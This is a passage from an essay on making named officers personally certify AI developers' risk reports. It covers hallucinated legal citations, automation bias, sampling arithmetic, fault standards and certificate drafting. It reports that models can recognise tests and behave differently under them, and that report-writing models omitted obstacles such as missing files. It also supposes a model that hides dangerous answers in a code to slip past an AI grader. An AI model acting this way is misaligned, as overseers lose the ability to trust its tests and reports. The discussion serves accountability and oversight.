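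In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter about manufacturing records that AI had drafted without adequate human review, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026).

### Lawyers who sign for cases that do not exist

Court filings are close to a natural experiment on whether signing a document makes people check an AI model's work. Lawyers who sign filings in American federal courts have long certified that the legal arguments are sound to the best of their knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. That duty did not change when chatbots began citing cases that don't exist.

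This is also one of the easiest kinds of check. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, but requires only skills the lawyer already has.

Invented citations have continued regardless. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed British cases, and added seven in September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026). In August a Florida appeals court found at least 46 "hallucinations" in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred them to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that another judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

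The penalties vary widely. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then in October ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

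Other lawyers have paid much less. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, accepted responsibility even though he said he had received the brief at the last minute, which would have left him little time to check it.

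Signers who know the risk can still make these errors. The blogger Markus Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. When the lawyer learned that he had quoted passages the cases did not contain, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks, and his description of the cases was still wrong. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not penalized.

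These cases prove that some professionals will sign without making an easy check, even when their own money and reputation are at stake, but they don't show how common this is. Lee counts failures, and nobody has counted the filings in which a lawyer used AI, found an invented case and deleted it. The number of failures could rise because more lawyers use AI, or because judges and opponents have started looking for invented cases. There is also no comparison group of lawyers who use the same tools but don't have to sign, so nobody can measure how many errors the signature prevents, and it may prevent many.

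Lawyers also have opponents with a strong reason to find their mistakes. Developers usually have no such opponent with access to the records behind their safety reports, so a similar error in a report could stay hidden longer.

### People who do check

Carelessness is only part of the difficulty. People who examine a case themselves can still defer to a machine's answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's suggestion, and some of these ratings were deliberately wrong.

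The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46. Expertise helped a good deal, but the experts still misrated more than half of the images with wrong suggestions, even though they could see the images themselves and were free to disagree.

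Training in AI does not remove the effect either. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's ordinary advice and scored an average of 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73 percent.

Both experiments were small, and participants faced no penalty for wrong answers. A QP or an engineer who could lose her right to sign might check more carefully. But the radiologists' results weaken the case for the provision in the draft Annex 22 that lets a company test a model less if a person reviews its output. The reviewer sees the model's answer before forming her own, as the radiologists did when they performed badly. A company could reduce the problem by having her judge a sample of cases without seeing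 the model's answers, then comparing her answers with the model's.

### What 300 clean records prove

Suppose an AI model has graded 100,000 answers from a safety test as acceptable or dangerous. The signer's staff grade a random 300 without seeing the model's grades and find that the model graded all of them correctly. The signer might feel entitled to certify the whole set.

If a fraction *p* of the records are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faults is:

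*(1 − p)ⁿ*

At a fault rate of 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 clean records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical standard, her result therefore rules out only fault rates above about 1 percent, so as many as 1,000 of the 100,000 grades could still be wrong. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the size of a clean sample to estimate the highest plausible fault rate.

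Now suppose the true error rate is 0.1 percent, so 100 grades are wrong. A sample of 300 records has only a 26 percent chance of including any of them, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. A hundred harmless answers marked as dangerous would waste some of the developer's time, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent marked as acceptable could change the report's conclusion.

A sample large enough for the whole set may be far too small for its parts. If the 100,000 answers are split equally among ten categories of danger, a random 300 will include about 30 from each. If all 30 are clean, the signer can rule out only fault rates above roughly 10 percent, so about 950 of the 10,000 grades in the category on biological weapons could be wrong. Bhandari's client would have had the same problem with a general sample of its deviations, because the fault lay entirely at one site.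 A signer can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from each category that matters.

These calculations also depend on the checkers recognizing every fault in the sample. If they catch only half, roughly as the experienced radiologists did when the suggestion was wrong, a fault rate of 2 percent is still plausible after 300 records appear clean. The larger sample's chance of revealing at least one fault when the rate is 0.1 percent also falls, from 95 percent to 78 percent.

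A developer could use a second AI model as the checker, since it can regrade all 100,000 answers overnight. This is useful if the two models make different mistakes. If both were trained on similar data, they may give the same wrong grades, and the signer will mistake their agreement for accuracy. The EPA's reference test avoids a similar problem because the testers bring separate equipment and use a method whose accuracy the agency has already established.

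With enough staff time, a signer can therefore state how many records of an AI model's grades her team checked, how they chose them, and how many faults they found. She could state that all the grades are correct only if her team had checked every record.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Sampling works because the records in the sample resemble the ones outside it. The staff examine 300 grades chosen at random from the full 100,000. When the product is an AI model, the tests sample only its behaviour under test, which may differ from its behaviour when the public uses it.

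For most products, behavior in tests is close enough to behavior in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception because their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only then. Further laboratory tests would also have shown low emissions. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

AI models can also recognize tests, though usually nobody has programmed them to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, 2026). OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model, recorded more signs than in earlier testing that the model recognized it was being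 evaluated, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. By the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.1 percent of such tests. If the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, the calculation puts no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere, and running 30,000 tests of the same kind would not help. A signer could honestly certify a perfect set of results for a dangerous model. A model may also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, but the signer cannot determine from the test results alone whether recognizing the test changed its behavior.

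A more ordinary problem is that AI models that write reports may leave out what they could not do. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the previous one to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. They matter to a signer because every sentence in such a report can be true. If a model summarises the forty valve tests but cannot open the log of test 31, it may describe the other thirty-nine accurately without mentioning that one is missing.

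A signer could find the missing test in minutes by comparing the summary with a list of planned tests that someone else drew up before testing began. Checking a sample of the summary's sentences would not reveal it. A further step, suggested by the power-plant rules, would be to require developers to count any missing result as a failure until someone explained it. Gaps would then make the report look worse, which would give staff a reason to fill them.

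Outsiders can check less than the signer can. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce, because developers withhold the test questions, the grading rules or the methods. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk report. Independent bodies had evaluated the model, but key passages of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not rerun the tests behind the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure they could observe.

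They argue for stricter rules at an academic conference. They recognize that publishing some tests would help people misuse the models, so their proposal would let reviewers see sensitive material in confidence. If a developer still could not share the evidence, it could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release.

Safety reports tend to mix two kinds of claim. "The model refused 94 percent of harmful requests in this test" describes a result. A signer inside the company can check it by opening the records, confirming which version of the model her staff tested, and having someone repeat part of the work. "The model is safe enough to release" is a judgement about the future. It assumes that the model behaves in use as it did under test, which those records cannot confirm.

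After release, she could draw a random sample of the model's real work, as far as users' privacy allowed, and apply the same arithmetic. This sample would be better evidence than another round of laboratory tests, as road measurements were for Volkswagen's cars. But by then the public would have been using the model for weeks, and rare kinds of harm might not appear in the sample.

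## Who answers when a signed report proves false

An AI developer publishes a risk report on a new model. According to the report, testers tried 4,000 times to get the model to help attack a water plant's control system and never got usable help. In fact, the model gave usable help four times. The company's chief risk officer had signed a certificate stating that the report described the test results accurately.

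Supporters of personal certification would say that the public now has someone to hold to account. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody identifiable signed the report.
2. She could have known that it was false.
3. She could have refused to sign.
4. Punishing her is fair and makes other signers more careful.

### Testing the premises

The officer's signature identifies the person who vouched for the report, who may not be the person who made it false. In the machinery group, the sales manager who wrote the side letter signed nothing that left his subsidiary. Investigators can also stop too early once they have a name, as Thompson observed of leaders who "take responsibility" after a disaster. Supporters of personal certification can answer that investigators only start with the signer, who knows which people gave her the figures and has a strong reason to name them. This works as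 long as the investigators keep going after they have spoken to her.

Anyone with access to the company's logs could in principle have found the four answers, but a competent person making a reasonable inquiry might still have missed them, because people can check only a sample of what machines produce. Supporters can keep the premise true by limiting the certificate to what she can establish, but she then promises the public less.

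Allan McDonald refused to sign for the *Challenger* launch, and his employer had someone else sign. A risk officer who expects the same may decide that she would lose her job by refusing and change nothing. However, executives take such posts voluntarily and for high pay, and the law can strengthen her power to refuse. It could bar the company from publishing the report without her signature and require it to tell the regulator if she declines. Her employer could still replace her a few months later and give another reason.

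The fourth premise joins two claims, and one can be true without the other. Punishing a signer who did nothing wrong might well deter others, who would demand more tests or refuse more reports. It would also ruin a careful person and discourage careful people from taking the job. Legislators can avoid the unfairness by punishing only signers who are at fault, but then there may be nobody to punish for a false report.

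### Four ways to sign the same false report

Suppose the law penalizes only the signer. What she did, and the fault standard, then determine whether anyone pays.

In the first case, the signer knew the report was false. She had read the log and seen the four answers, but she signed because the launch was on Monday. She is at fault under every standard, provided that prosecutors can prove what she read. That can be hard to prove. HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy was acquitted even though five former chief financial officers testified against him.

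In the second case she forgot to compare the summary with the log, which the company's procedure required. The comparison would have taken an hour and revealed the four answers. She was negligent but did not know that anything was wrong.

In the third case, an AI model graded the 4,000 answers and marked all four dangerous ones as harmless because the model under test had written them in an unusual code. Her staff regraded a random 300 and found no errors, but a sample of 300 would miss all four dangerous answers about 73 percent of the time. We assume that the regulator's guidance recommended this check and that nothing else looked suspicious.

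In the fourth case, a tester told her on Thursday that one answer looked usable, but nobody had had time to trace it. She emailed the chief executive to ask for a week's delay. He replied that her deputy would sign if she would not, so she signed the report, knowing it might be false but not that it was.

| What happened | Knowledge standard | Negligence standard | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
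| She knew | Signer | Signer | Signer |
| She skipped a check | No one | Signer | Signer |
| False data passed reasonable checks | No one | No one | Signer, though not at fault |
| She objected, then signed under pressure | No one | Signer | Signer |

Nobody can be punished in three of the four cases under a knowledge standard, or in one case under a negligence standard. Under strict liability, someone can be punished in all four, but in the third case that person did what the regulator recommended.

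The table does not show that, in the fourth case, no fault standard for the signer would make the chief executive liable, because he signed nothing. A general criminal law might apply if he had deliberately caused the officer to certify something he knew to be false, but neither of them knew it was false. The officer's email is the best evidence against her because it proves that she was aware of the risk, and under a recklessness standard she could be convicted on it. Such a prosecution would teach other officers to raise their doubts by telephone or keep quiet.

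Pressure would probably not excuse her. The Model Penal Code limits the defence of duress to threats of unlawful force, and a threat to let a deputy sign involves no force. A judge might consider the pressure in sentencing.

### Signers who avoid finding out

Courts have partly closed the gap that a knowledge standard leaves in the second case by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The leading American decision is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote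 a favourable opinion. Pentalpha began selling its fryer to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB.

SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging patent infringement, but had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before Sunbeam told it about SEB's lawsuit. The Supreme Court still ruled for SEB, holding that wilful blindness was enough. A wilfully blind person believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate action to avoid learning it. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to make a later denial plausible.

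A developer could do much the same with a safety report. Suppose its staff have seen the model help with an attack, and an executive suspects that it would do so again. The executive hires outside evaluators without telling them what the staff saw, then certifies their clean report.

Both parts of the test narrow who counts as wilfully blind. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too weak. The Model Penal Code is stricter on defendants in one respect, because it doesn't require a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Under *Global-Tech*, a risk officer who suspects some tests have failed, and so tells her staff to keep failed tests out of her inbox, is probably wilfully blind. An officer who forgets to open the log, or who feels vaguely uneasy but doesn't look into it, is not.

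Justice Kennedy dissented. He wrote that a person can think infringement is highly probable and still conclude that there is none, and that such a person does not know of any infringement. He also doubted that deliberate ignorance is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying. The lawyer may have good professional reasons for not knowing, but it is harder to think of a good reason for a signer, because the law appoints the signer to find out the facts.

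### Executives who did not know

The rule behind *Park*, the case of the food-chain president and the rodents, is called the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under it, an executive's liability depends on his authority, not on what he knew. It applies to offences that the legislature has already defined without requiring awareness, such as selling contaminated food. The U.S. Supreme Court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from such executives, though not the "objectively impossible". An executive who claims he was powerless must produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

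Park's lawyer asked the jury what a man with more than 800 shops could do except hire people he trusted. The Court answered that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park, as president, might still be able to keep 16 warehouses sanitary. It also noted that the Senate had voted in 1948 to punish only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but that the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

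Park paid only a small fine. The doctrine looked more serious after the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) for Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer. By one official estimate, about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating eggs contaminated with salmonella. Investigators traced the outbreak to Quality Egg, where they found rodents, holes in the walls and manure piled to the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

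Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still concluded that this was not a case of "a mere unaware corporate executive". Tests of the barns and hens had been coming back positive since 2006, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Employees had falsified records and bribed an inspector. The judge also fined each man $100,000.

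The three appeal judges disagreed about what the law required. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were liable for their own negligence in failing to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. Judge Gruender cast the second vote for the majority, but wrote separately that a conviction of this kind requires negligence and that imprisoning executives purely for their subordinates' offences would raise serious constitutional concerns. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought the Constitution forbade prison without a guilty mind. *DeCoster* is therefore weak authority for jailing an executive who was not negligent.

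Other courts have described the offence more severely. The Ninth Circuit called it "a form of strict criminal liability" in 2002, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025). In practice, prosecutors choose whom to charge. Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* notes that prosecutors had used the doctrine regularly over the previous decade, including after major food poisoning outbreaks.

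That order, signed by President Trump in May 2025, may make such cases rarer. It describes strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored" and directs prosecutors to concentrate on people who knew their conduct was unlawful (Federal Register, 2025). According to the National Law Review, this could weaken the *Park* doctrine but would probably have less effect in highly regulated industries, where executives can be presumed to know the rules. The order defines the offences it covers as violations of federal regulations, whereas Park was found to have broken a statute and the DeCosters admitted breaking one.

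For AI, the order's instructions to rule-writers may matter more. Any new regulation with criminal penalties should state the fault standard for each element of the offence, and one that imposes strict liability must go to the White House for review. A federal agency therefore could not easily leave the fault standard for an AI safety certificate vague. But the order exempts laws related to national security, and the government might argue that this exemption covers rules on catastrophic AI risks.

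None of the AI laws described earlier creates the kind of offence that *Park* requires, so the doctrine does not yet apply to a false risk report. If Congress created one, liability would depend on who had the power to prevent the violation, regardless of who signed. The chief executive in the fourth case could be liable, because he could have delayed the launch and had an email asking him to. The risk officer in the third case would not be liable under the Eighth Circuit's reading, which requires negligence. Under the stricter reading, she would have to argue that nobody could have prevented an error that reasonable checks failed to reveal.

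### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discuss a version of the third case. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. But a machine that learns from experience can do things neither could predict.

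Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control over the lift to be blamed fairly, and that society must either give up such machines or find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

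In a footnote, Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis made by a machine that detects lung cancer and assume responsibility for it, which is close to signing a certificate. Matthias rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and if every machine came with one, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker for safety reports, because a developer releases few enough models to afford experts for every report, even if those experts cannot regrade every answer.

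Matthias also allows that the lift's maker may be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. A risk report is such a warning. A developer may be unable to predict what its model will do for a stranger next year, but it decides what the report claims. Matthias's problem applies in full to a signer who certifies that "the model is safe", but much less to one who certifies the test results.

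*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. The third case gives some support to both claims. Somebody may have chosen the grading model without testing it on coded answers. If that was careless, that person is to blame, though they may be as hard to identify as the people responsible at General Motors. If everyone took proper care, then perhaps nobody deserves blame, and the law has no reason to assign it. People harmed by the false report would still need compensation and an explanation.

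Another answer is for a sufficiently senior person to accept responsibility in advance, as Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose for autonomous weapons in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A strict-liability certificate works in much the same way. The officer who signs it has consented and receives the pay and prestige of the post, so she cannot complain that the penalty surprised her.

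A signer's consent makes the penalty less unfair, but it doesn't make her guilty. Maximilian Kiener's *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) rejects the idea that people can take on liability in this way but argues that they can take on answerability. Duff's distinction suggests the same. A signer can promise to explain a false report whatever caused it, and she can keep that promise even when she is blameless. She would have to describe how the grading model failed, what her staff checked and why they stopped at 300 answers. A good explanation should protect her from punishment.

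### Moral crumple zones

A good explanation may not protect the signer's reputation if the public treats her as a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two relatively junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back. The plane hit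 the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

News reports concentrated on the pilots. Some mentioned only later in the article that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes part of this imbalance to certification. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. American rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as computers took over more of the flying.

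The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed a similar pattern. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because a valve had jammed open and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. Early headlines blamed human error.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

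A risk officer has more power than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, because she has days rather than minutes, can ask for more tests, and holds a senior post. But like the pilot, she is legally responsible for a whole system and controls only part of it. If the company has a compliance assistant sign instead, as the EU's AI Act allows for its declaration of conformity, the signer's position is much closer to the pilot's.

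Elish also offers a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. This order seems to matter, and a signature reverses it because it names someone before any investigation. Elish's argument concerns public blame more than legal liability, so the officer in the third case could win in court and still never work in the industry again.

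### Laws that require a human

Legislators often respond to doubts about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency that bought it shift responsibility to the reviewer.

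Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on it. Regulators could require similar evidence that a signer's checks work, by planting twenty known errors in a draft safety report and counting how many the checks find. If they find only two, the signature adds little assurance, even if the penalty for signing a false report is severe.

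Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that adding a person to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both as easily as the strengths, though lawmakers tend to assume it will combine the strengths. Lawmakers also seldom say why they are putting a person into an automated process. The person may be there to catch errors, to slow the process down or to take the blame. A person needs time, training and authority to catch errors, but none of these to take the blame. If a certification law provides only a penalty, the signer is, in effect, there to take the blame.

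### The company's own liability

Much of the unfairness goes away if the law holds the company liable regardless of who signs. The company chose the grading model, set the launch date and will collect the revenue. It can absorb a penalty that would bankrupt an individual. If it has to pay for every false report, even one that passed reasonable checks, it also has a reason to look for better checks than the regulator recommends.

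Strict liability also has a drawback here. A company that pays for each false sentence will want to say less, so the law would have to specify what a report must contain.

Penalties on companies can also be too small or too late to influence anyone. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of an aircraft it had chartered to Air Algérie, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). The court imposed the maximum fine, €225,000, twelve years after the crash killed 116 people. That is less than €2,000 per death. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Park* that Congress had a similar worry about American food law and did not want businesses to treat the law's penalties as a "license fee".

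A personal duty adds something to company liability because it gives a particular officer the task of opening the log on Thursday night and a reason to do it. Even a large fine on the company does not assign that task to anyone. The benefit depends on the company being unable to use her signature to reduce its own liability.

Some laws have let a company avoid penalties by relying on someone else's signature. The American food statute of 1938 exempted dealers from its ordinary criminal penalties if they had received the goods in good faith and held a guaranty signed by the supplier. This made sense for a shopkeeper selling sealed tins. It would make less sense for a developer holding an outside evaluator's certificate, because the developer built the model and decided what the evaluator could see.

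A company can also shift blame to the officer who signed. Under California's SB 53, a developer could claim the good-faith exemption by arguing that it reasonably relied on a qualified officer who certified the report. It could then dismiss her and say it had dealt with the problem. The argument should fail if the company gave her too little time or ignored her objection, but the regulator would first have to discover that.

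Legislators can use both kinds of liability. Acme Markets pleaded guilty to the same violations for which the jury convicted its president, and Quality Egg pleaded guilty along with the DeCosters. A law could make the developer pay for any false report, without proof of fault, and punish the signer only if she knew it was false or was careless. In the third case, the company would pay, the officer would explain the false report, and nobody would go to prison. The fourth case would still require a rule against pressuring the signer, like the one that protects unit members in aviation. Without it, the officer who asked for a week's delay could lose her career while the chief executive who refused it kept his job.

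## Drafting a personal certificate for an AI developer's risk report

Even if legislators settle how to divide liability between the developer and the signer, someone still has to write the words she signs.

In this example, a developer must send a regulator a risk report on its models every quarter. AI agents run most of the tests, a second model grades the answers, and a third drafts the summary. The head of testing understands this process better than anyone else in the company, and she has about three weeks after the quarter ends to check the report.

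### What others have proposed

No current AI law requires such a certificate, though early drafts of SB 1047 came closest. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* argues that AI companies resemble listed companies before 2002 because they know more than outsiders, they gain from favourable reports, and nobody has to verify what they publish. Besides personal certification, it proposes forbidding companies to deflect blame by treating an AI system as a legal person.

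The proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would require developers to name a responsible officer and file confidential quarterly disclosures on how far they had automated their own AI research, including the share of AI output that a human had examined. It would penalize developers for knowingly false statements but would not require the officer to certify anything.

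Other proposals focus on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model caused, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not argue in defence that the model "acted on its own". *AI Accountability from the Outside In* suggests that company law may eventually move the same way, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role, because AI can cause harm without anyone having the guilty state of mind that many laws require. By contrast, a Hogan Lovells article predicts that American prosecutors will use the *Park* doctrine in cases about corporate use of AI, which would expose executives to prosecution even if they had signed nothing.

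British financial regulators hold named managers to account and are working out how this applies to AI. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent to the Mills Review, written for the Financial Conduct Authority, wanted to change the accountability model. But the review recommended that the authority clarify how the rules apply when decisions are spread across several systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, and it is unclear what those steps are when software makes the decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that a parliamentary committee had asked for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance managers need. Anyone drafting a certificate for AI test results has to answer a similar question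 about how much assurance the signer needs.

### The letters auditors already require

Before an auditor approves a company's accounts, the chief executive and finance chief normally sign a management representation letter, which confirms in writing what they have told the auditor. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has a standard for these letters, and an older edition, *Management Representations*, includes a model. In it, the officers confirm "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that the accounts are fair, that they have handed over all the financial records, and that they know of no allegations of fraud beyond any they list.

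The standard also calls for management to confirm that there are no side agreements the auditor hasn't seen. The machinery group's finance chief could have signed that honestly, because nobody had told her about the side letter. But an auditor may seek letters from other people, and the sales manager would have been a good choice.

Officers can write exceptions into this letter, which they cannot do in a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. The template wording lets them confirm that they know of no fraud allegations "except for" one discussed at a particular board meeting. An officer with a doubt can therefore disclose it and still sign.

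Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), a standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence an auditor must collect. If the letter conflicts with that evidence and the auditor cannot resolve the conflict, the auditor must reconsider whether management is competent and honest. The auditor may also ask the signers to confirm that they made whatever inquiries they considered appropriate. This resembles a duty of reasonable inquiry, except that the signers decide how much inquiry is enough.

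An officer's refusal to sign has consequences that do not depend on anyone's goodwill. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, the auditor then cannot give a clean opinion and ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws. Investors learn that something is wrong, even if the officer never publicly explains why she refused.

### Who should sign

There is a case for having the chief executive sign, because they can delay a launch, and for having the head of testing sign, because they can judge the tests. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies requires both kinds of signer. According to myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*, which reproduces the wording, the highest-ranking executive signs with the chief information security officer, or with the senior officer who runs the cybersecurity programme if there isn't one. But two people who sign the same sentence can each assume that the other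 has checked it.

It would be better for the head of testing to certify the report and the checks behind it, and for the chief executive to certify that he gave her what she needed and did not press her to sign. The chief executive who refused his risk officer a week's delay could not honestly have signed the second statement.

### Before release or afterwards

A certificate signed after the quarter ends comes too late to stop the release of a model in the quarter's second week. If the law bars release until the head of testing signs, she can hold a model back, as a Qualified Person can hold back a batch of medicine. But she then has to decide when the company most wants her to sign, and before anyone has seen how the public uses the model.

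The developer in this example therefore needs a certificate before it releases a new or substantially changed model, and another each quarter that adds evidence from real use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want conclusions to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. A certificate should do the same, and set a deadline for telling the regulator that it has lapsed. ARI's proposal gives developers four business days to report a major change in research automation, which seems reasonable here too.

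Staff must also keep records as they work. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, New York requires companies to base their cybersecurity certificates on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance, and to keep those records for five years. An investigator can then see what information the signer had when she signed.

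### True results or stated checks

The public would prefer a promise that the results are true, but a signer who checks only a sample cannot know whether they all are. She can truthfully certify that her staff made specified checks, but a careless company could do the same after choosing weak ones.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list several types of claims in a risk report that need different treatment, including claims that precautions are adequate or that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report should present these as the company's opinion and give its reasons. Their list also includes claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The head of testing can certify that the capability did not appear in a stated set of tests, if the report describes those tests.

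*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar view of safety cases, which are organized arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It argues that safety claims should be conditional rather than absolute because developers keep discovering what their systems can do. One of its examples is a claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse tests. Staff can test that claim far more easily than a claim that the system is "safe".

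The draft certificate below combines the two approaches. The signer certifies the checks that were done and the known limits, and states that after reasonable inquiry she believes the report describes the test results accurately. To prevent weak checks, the regulator should set a minimum level of checking and require the certificate to give numbers. "Staff regraded 300 answers in each of ten categories and found four errors" lets the reader judge the checks, whereas "We reviewed the AI's grading" could describe ten minutes' work.

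An outside audit would help, but it can't yet give complete assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

### Which fault standard makes her look

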